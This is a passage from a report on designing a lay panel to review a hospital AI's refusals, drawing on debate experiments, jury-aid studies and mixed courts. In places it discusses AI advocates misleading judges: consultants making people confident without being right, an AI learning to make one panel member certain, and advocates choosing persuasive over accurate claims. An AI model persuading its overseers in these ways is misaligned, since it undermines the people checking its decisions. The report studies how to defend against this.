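They also tried *confidence-weighted voting*, in which each vote is weighted by the voter's confidence. Suppose two people vote to overturn a refusal, with confidence ratings of 40 and 45, and a third votes to uphold it, with a rating of 90. A simple majority would overturn the refusal, but the weighted vote would uphold it by 90 to 85. This method gave the right answer in 65.3 per cent of groups after the debate.

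The difference between 62.5 and 65.3 per cent is only two groups out of 72, so it is very weak evidence that weighting helps. There is better evidence that confident answers are more likely to be right. Among people who judged debates alone or before a discussion, 61 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 74 per cent of those with a confidence rating of at least 75. Khan and colleagues found something similar in their story debates, where answers given with at least 75 per cent confidence were right 94 per cent of the time.

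Weighting could still backfire if an advocate makes people confident without making them right, as the consultants did. An AI trained on weighted verdicts might learn to make one member completely certain instead of persuading a majority. This is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

The researchers assembled the 72 groups afterwards from answers that people had given separately. The groups never met, so the results show what voting would have produced if those people had formed panels. If three people voted independently and each was right 59 per cent of the time, the average across all 324 participants, their majority would be right about 63 per cent of the time, which is nearly the same as the groups' result.

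But groups did much worse than the overall figure when most of their members shared a false belief at the start. In half of the groups, most members started with the true general belief, and the majority was right 83 per cent of the time after the debate. In the other half, most started with the false belief, and the majority was right only 42 per cent of the time. Debate had raised that rate from 19 per cent, but it was still worse than a coin toss.

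### Discussion after a debate

In another experiment, 127 people read a debate and then joined a text chat in groups of two to four. A researcher acted as a neutral coordinator, encouraged everyone to take part, and closed the chat after 3 to 10 minutes. The share of participants who were right fell from 63.0 per cent before the discussion to 62.2 per cent afterwards, because six people corrected a mistake and seven abandoned a right answer. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 66 to 71.

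This fits older research on groups, which found that they tend to settle on the right answer only if someone can show that it is right. The people in these chats couldn't look up the answer and had all read the same debate, so they had little new information to share.

The experiment is also a weak test of jury deliberation, although it is the closest available test of a lay panel. Group members typed for ten minutes, whereas juries talk for hours, and some groups had only two people. Members didn't have to agree and each gave their own final answer, so the experiment can't show what verdicts the groups would have reached.

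Carro and colleagues also had 105 people discuss a debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements. The participants' accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could easily be chance.

### Panels of language models

The researchers repeated the technology debates with AI judges, which let them test many more panels. Without assigned beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 79 per cent afterwards, while GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers then instructed each panel member to hold either the true or the false general belief. In half of the panels, most members were assigned the false one.

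Discussion did not help panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. With seven members, their accuracy went from 50.9 per cent before discussion to 48.1 per cent after. Panels that mixed five different models and gave each member a different demographic background improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The difference between these two changes was too large to be plausibly due to chance. Three-member panels showed a similar but weaker pattern.

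The panels of copies seem to have conformed to the majority. In three-member panels, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers during discussion 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, 54 per cent of minority judges gave way and only 5 per cent of majority judges did. Accuracy then fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Much of this damage occurred in panels where most members held the true belief, which went from 93 to 82 per cent. (The researchers counted a panel that failed to agree as wrong.)

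These results give only limited support to the idea that a hospital should seat panelists with varied backgrounds, though that may be good advice. The mixed panels varied both the models and the backgrounds, so we can't tell which helped. They were also more accurate than the panels of copies before any debate began. And a model that keeps defending a false belief assigned in its instructions may behave quite differently from a person who sincerely holds that belief.

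Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy for AI judges with a false belief. They were less confident when they answered correctly, because the right answer conflicted with what the researchers had told them to believe. Weighting votes by confidence would therefore give extra weight to their mistakes. The same could happen on a human panel if the members who misunderstood the statistics were also the most confident.

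Using seven AI judges instead of three did not reliably improve accuracy under any of the procedures. The theory of shared errors would predict this result for panels of copies.

### Comparing the panel with the AI

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, but the hospital needs to know whether its panel would do better than the AI system it can overrule. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, made a similar comparison. They asked 192 people difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and let them consult GPT-3.5. Half also saw AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

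People who saw the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who didn't. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer. The arguments were a single round with no rebuttals, so this was a weak test of debate.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed people GPT-4's answers and let them check the claims online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong. Unlike the judges in most of the debate experiments, the hospital's panel would know which answer an AI system had already chosen, and might similarly read the evidence as support for the refusal.

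The best result from the technology debates was 65 per cent accuracy. Under the break-even condition, a panel that is right 65 per cent of the time, whether the AI was right or wrong, reduces errors only if more than 35 per cent of the disputed decisions are wrong. If 5 per cent are wrong, it raises the number of errors per 1,000 disputes from 50 to 350. If 40 per cent are wrong, it lowers the number from 400 to 350. A panel as accurate as the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, at 88 per cent, would reduce errors if more than 12 per cent of the disputed decisions were wrong.

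The 35 per cent figure is only an illustration. With 72 groups, the true accuracy of confidence-weighted voting could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 75 per cent, which puts the break-even point between 25 and 46 per cent. The participants were choosing between two statements, and nobody told them that an AI had already decided or that they needed strong evidence to reverse its decision. The researchers wrote the statements without having experts verify them, and made the false ones plausible. They also assigned the debaters' positions, so the debates don't show how people would fare against an AI that could choose the false claim they were most likely to believe.

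The calculation also assumes that the panel is equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, which the experiment gives us reason to doubt. With confidence-weighted voting, groups were right 86 per cent of the time when most members had started with the true belief and 44 per cent when most had started with the false one. The groups were split evenly between these two kinds only because the researchers arranged it.

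Suppose the panel tends to start with the same beliefs as the AI, for example because both assume that 6,000 patients are better evidence than 25. Most members then begin with a false belief when the AI is wrong, so *s* is 44 per cent, and with a true one when it is right, so *f* is 14 per cent. This panel would help if more than about 24 per cent of the disputed decisions were wrong, although it would miss more than half of the errors.

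If the panel instead tends to initially believe the opposite of what the AI concluded, *s* is 86 per cent and *f* is 56 per cent. The panel would catch most of the AI's errors, but it would reduce the total number of errors only if more than about 39 per cent of the disputed decisions were wrong. The figures for both panels are based on the same measured accuracies, so the hospital would need to know how its panel's beliefs relate to the AI's mistakes, as well as how often the panel is right.

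## Procedures that help lay panels judge better

Most people in the debate experiments judged with little help. Courts have spent decades looking for ways to make jurors' work easier, and a panel could use some of those methods. A procedure is worth adopting only if it makes the hospital's panel better at telling wrong refusals from right ones, but most studies of these procedures measured something easier, such as whether jurors felt better informed.

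### Notes and questions

Traditionally, jurors listened in silence and wrote nothing down. Notes should help them remember the evidence, and questions should clear up misunderstandings. *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (Heuer and Penrod, 1996) describes two field experiments on these practices. In 67 Wisconsin trials, the researchers decided at random whether jurors could take notes or question witnesses, then surveyed the jurors, judges and lawyers. They later repeated the experiment in 160 trials across 33 states.

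In the larger experiment, 87 per cent of jurors who were allowed to take notes did so, but by their own account they recalled the evidence no better than the others. Jurors asked questions in 51 of the 71 trials that allowed them, and felt somewhat better informed as a result. The Jury Expert reports averages of 2.3 to 5.1 questions per trial, or less than one an hour.

Opponents had predicted that notes would distract jurors and that jurors who asked questions would start taking sides. Heuer and Penrod found neither problem in their experiments. A critic in Judicature (2016) replies that questioning threatens jurors' neutrality in ways that are hard to detect. The experiments could have missed such harm, as well as real benefits, because each jury heard a different case and the researchers relied on what participants told them.

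Mock trials can test memory directly. Dann and colleagues describe one by Rosenhan, Eisner and Robinson, in which students who took notes remembered more of the trial. In another, by ForsterLee and Horowitz, juries that took notes were better at recognising facts from the case and rejecting statements that nobody had made.

The hospital's panel could have a searchable transcript instead of notes, which would help if an AI advocate made dozens of claims in a few minutes. Letting the panel ask questions is less likely to help, because each AI system will use its answers to win. In the technology debates, people who questioned a lone AI consultant abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones.

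### The mitochondrial DNA experiment

Dann and colleagues compared four aids by showing every jury the same 70-minute video. In the case it showed, a masked man had robbed a bank, and the police had found two hairs in a discarded sweatshirt. The prosecution's expert testified that DNA from the hairs matched the defendant's and that about 6 of the 29,000 white men in the area would match. The defence expert agreed that the samples matched but put the number at 57. She said the FBI had not properly allowed for heteroplasmy, in which one person's cells carry slightly different versions of this DNA.

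The researchers assigned ten eight-person juries to each of six groups:

- no aids
- notes
- notes, and written questions to experts
- notes, and a checklist that led jurors through the DNA evidence in seven questions
- notes, and a notebook containing the experts' slides, a glossary and a list of witnesses
- all four aids

Jurors answered eight factual questions about the DNA evidence before and after deliberating. A longer version of the test added two questions about probability. Before deliberation, no aid made a reliable difference to the factual scores. The table shows the results after deliberation, adjusted for jurors' education. A smaller p-value means chance is less likely to produce a difference that large.

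| Comparison after deliberation | Eight factual questions | With the two probability questions |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook against no notebook | Better (p = 0.04) | Better (p = 0.04) |
| Checklist against no checklist | Unclear (p = 0.06) | Better (p = 0.03) |
| Notes and notebook against notes only | Better (p = 0.01) | Better (p = 0.05) |
| All four aids against notes only | Better (p = 0.01) | Better (p = 0.006) |
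| Each aided group against no aids | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Hans, who worked on the experiment, concludes that the notebooks and checklists helped. The last row makes this less certain. Juries with notebooks did better than juries with only notes, but not reliably better than juries with no aids, so the juries with only notes may have done unusually badly. The researchers also made many comparisons, so a few p-values near 0.04 are weak evidence.

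Jurors approved of the aids but didn't always use them as intended. Only two of the 20 juries with checklists tried to work through the questions together, and both stopped about halfway. Optional aids may also do the least for the jurors who most need them, because those jurors seem less likely to use them. When jurors were allowed to take notes, 98 per cent of those with postgraduate education did, compared with 40 per cent of those who had not finished high school. Jurors who asked questions had also taken more science and mathematics courses than those who didn't.

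Deliberation raised the average factual score only from 5.6 to 5.8 out of 8, although 77 per cent of jurors said it had helped them understand the expert evidence. It also seems to have made the prosecutor's fallacy more common, in this case the claim that the DNA left about a 1 per cent chance that someone else had committed the crime. The share of jurors who rejected this claim fell from 43 per cent before deliberation to 32 per cent afterwards. Dann and colleagues point out, though, that a juror who considered guilt and innocence equally likely on the other evidence could correctly arrive at about 1 per cent.

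Because every jury saw the same evidence, the experiment can't show whether any aid helps jurors tell strong evidence from weak. A notebook might help the hospital's panel understand both AI systems without improving its *s* or *f*.

### Tutorials and instructions

Jurors may still get a calculation wrong after being told how to do it. In an experiment that Dann and colleagues describe, Schklar and Diamond told 219 students about a DNA match with a one-in-a-billion chance of coincidence and a 2 in 100 chance of laboratory error, or the same figures reversed. The chance of a false match is about 2 in 100 either way. An expert explained to some of the students how to combine the figures, but they still made systematic mistakes.

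Doing most of the calculation for people works better. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 127 German law students and 27 professional judges what a DNA match meant. When the evidence came as percentages, fewer than 1 per cent of the students and 12.5 per cent of the judges answered correctly. Others got the evidence in whole numbers and were also told how many true and false matches to expect if the authorities tested every man in Germany. Over 43 per cent of the students and 68 per cent of the judges in this group answered correctly. Because this group also had extra information, the experiment doesn't show that whole numbers alone made the difference.

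The hospital could likewise tell its panel how many of every 1,000 refusals were wrong instead of quoting an error rate. But counting all patients would favor the defending AI, while counting only those with the subtype would favor its opponent. Someone neutral would have to prepare the figures or show both counts.

Tutorials could teach panel members about research flaws that mock jurors tend to miss, such as confounds and experimenter bias. According to Hans, a few studies suggest that training helps people understand statistics and scientific causation. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, made a video about the patent system that greatly increased viewers' knowledge in a small study. Some patent lawyers objected that it favored the patent office and could bias jurors. A hospital's tutorial could have the same problem if it warned about small samples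 but didn't mention that a large sample may contain the wrong patients.

Giving jurors more knowledge doesn't guarantee sensitisation, as the failed instructions about eyewitnesses show. Jones and Kovera's visual demonstration did sensitise jurors, so a tutorial that works through examples would probably work better than a list of warnings.

The hospital could test its tutorial by giving trained and untrained people practice disputes with known answers. If training raised *s* and *f* together, it would have made people more suspicious. The practice disputes would need to include misleading arguments from AI systems, since a tutorial based on courtroom experts might not prepare people for them.

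### Verdict forms and early discussion

A verdict form can require a panel to answer the questions its decision depends on. Courts call the result a special verdict, as opposed to a general verdict of guilty or not guilty. Hans describes a survey by Avani Mehta Sood in which most respondents thought such questions would help jurors apply the law and organise their discussion, though this is only their opinion. The main objection is that whoever writes the questions gains power at the jury's expense.

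The form should also explain the burden of proof. In the DNA experiment, juries asked the judge 28 questions during deliberation, 21 of them about reasonable doubt.

Separate questions can also produce a result that most panel members oppose. Suppose the hospital's panel must overturn the refusal if the biological explanation is sound and the likely benefit is large enough. One member accepts both points, two accept only the first, and two accept only the second. Each point wins by three votes to two, so the panel must overturn the refusal, although four of the five members would uphold it. The hospital would have to decide beforehand whether the answers or the members' overall votes should decide the outcome. The answers would still show a specialist reviewing the decision which point the panel got wrong.

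Arizona lets jurors in civil cases discuss the evidence before the trial ends. *Speaking Rights* argues that this lets them test their first impressions against what the others know, and gives them an alternative to forbidden conversations. Dann and colleagues left this reform out of their experiment and call it one of the more controversial ones. In an AI debate, early discussion could lead a majority to form before the second system has replied. Members would have little time to forget the evidence in a short hearing, so the hospital could make them wait until the end to discuss it.

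Panels could also be told not to vote immediately. In the DNA experiment, 39 of the 60 juries voted within two minutes of starting. Eleven of these (28 per cent) never reached a verdict, compared with three of the other 21 (14 per cent), though chance could explain the difference. Hans and colleagues argue that postponing the vote helps juries recall more facts. If so, waiting might also bring out facts that only one member remembers.

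### Seating specialists

In the DNA experiment, jurors' education predicted their understanding much more strongly than any of the aids did. This supports the old idea of choosing jurors who already know the subject instead of training ordinary ones.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor, recommends juries with relevant expertise in The Regulatory Review's *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*. His historical examples include a 1394 jury of cooks and fishmongers that tried a man for selling bad food, and the merchant juries that Louisiana used until 1846. Such juries are now rare, but a 1987 Delaware statute allows judges to order a special jury in a complex civil case if a party asks for one.

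Frazier relies on the complexity exception from the *Japanese Electronic Products* case. The court considered the size of the lawsuit, the difficulty of its concepts, and how hard it was to separate the issues. Frazier expects lawsuits over generative AI to meet all three tests. His example is a libel suit against OpenAI, which raised the question of why models "hallucinate" false information.

But a dispute about an AI system doesn't always require expertise in AI. Someone who understood exactly how the hospital's system worked might still not know whether the disease's subtype responds differently to the drug. The hospital would do better to look for people who know about the disease and about small samples.

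A panel of specialists would be less representative of the public, which matters most when the dispute involves values. Hans also warns that specialists have biases of their own, and that a single expert can dominate a jury. She cites two mock-jury studies by Bergold and Kovera in which members of diverse juries made more high-quality contributions to deliberation. Those studies measured the quality of discussion, so they don't show that a diverse panel would outperform specialists on a technical question.

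A more serious risk is that specialists share the errors of their field. If the AI system learned from the same medical literature as the specialists, they may miss the mistakes that the panel exists to correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 disputed refusals are wrong, and half of these errors come from a mistaken belief that most specialists hold. A specialist panel overturns 10 of those 100 refusals, 90 of the other 100 wrong ones, and 40 of the 800 right ones. Errors fall from 200 to 140. If the specialists did not share the belief and overturned 180 of the 200 wrong refusals, errors would fall to 60.

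Ordinary people might not catch the errors that specialists missed, since they might find the mistaken belief just as convincing. The hospital could instead include a specialist from a neighbouring field, who might be less attached to that belief.

### Mixing lay and professional members

The hospital could also combine specialists and laypeople, as mixed courts do. *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union* counts 18 EU member states with such courts for criminal cases and 16 for civil ones. In principle, the professionals bring knowledge, and the lay members bring independence and the community's values.

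Hans and colleagues report that lay members rarely disagree with the professionals. Casper and Zeisel found that German lay judges seldom affected verdicts on guilt but had some influence on sentences. In the Argentine province of Córdoba, eight lay members sit with three professional judges and can outvote them. More than three-quarters of verdicts there are unanimous, but nobody knows how much of this is deference rather than real agreement. When the two groups disagree, the lay members tend to be more lenient. Japan's mixed courts have six lay members and three professionals, and a majority must include at least one professional.

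Ivković's *Ears of the Deaf* analyses mixed courts using status characteristics theory, which holds that groups expect more from high-status members and give them more influence. The professional judge also has practical advantages. Hans and colleagues note that the professional presides over the hearing and that lay judges generally don't see the case file beforehand. Lay judges speak up more when they know the subject or when the professional invites their views.

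Deference can improve a panel's accuracy. In the earlier example, a statistician is right 80 per cent of the time and four lay members are each right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the best rule is to follow the statistician unless all four lay members disagree with her, which makes the panel right about 80.5 per cent of the time. The lay members then add only half a percentage point, so the hospital would need another reason to include them.

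Lay members might add more if the statistician had a blind spot they didn't share, but only if they said what they thought. Hans and colleagues suggest testing whether lay judges contribute more when they speak first or hold a preliminary discussion among themselves. The hospital could have its lay members record their votes before the statistician speaks. This would protect them from her influence, but not from that of the AI advocates the whole panel had just heard.

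In South Korea, juries only advise the judge, who makes the final decision. A hospital that let a panel advise and a professional decide would avoid most of the panel's wrongful overturns, provided the professional was good at recognising them. It would also lose correct overturns whenever the professional wrongly rejected the panel's advice.

### Changing what the advocates can do

A neutral expert could help when a panel can't tell which AI system's criticisms are sound. The DNA experiment tested something similar. Jurors couldn't question the experts on the video, so the researchers put the jurors' questions to independent DNA specialists by telephone and gave the jurors written answers. Juries that could ask questions did not score reliably better. This was a weak test because 20 juries asked only 49 questions, and no jury asked which witness was right.

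The objection to a neutral expert is that she may decide the case in the panel's place. If the panel accepts whatever she says, the hospital could ask her directly instead. An AI system in this role would be cheaper, but it could have the same blind spots as the advocates, and members might trust it more because it was not assigned to argue a side.

Giving both sides equal resources helps prevent a false claim from succeeding because the opponent couldn't check it. For the hospital, this would mean giving both sides the same model, computing time and access to patients' records. Equal resources would not help against obfuscated arguments, and two copies of one model may overlook the same evidence.

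Limits on length and speed have more direct support. AI persuaders lost their advantage over coached debaters when researchers held the AI to human speed and length. Dann and colleagues listed time limits for each side among the reforms proposed for jury trials, but did not test them. The persuasion studies measured how much opinions changed, so they don't show that limits would make a panel more accurate.

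A cap on the number of claims might work better than a cap on words. If an advocate could make only eight claims and got 30 per cent of them wrong, its opponent would have only two or three false claims to refute. But the advocate would choose its eight most persuasive claims, which may not be its most accurate.

Strict limits can also favour the side with the simpler argument, which in the hospital's dispute is the AI defending the refusal. The hospital could let each side make the same number of claims but allow more space for replies. Nobody has tested whether this would help a panel reach the right answer.
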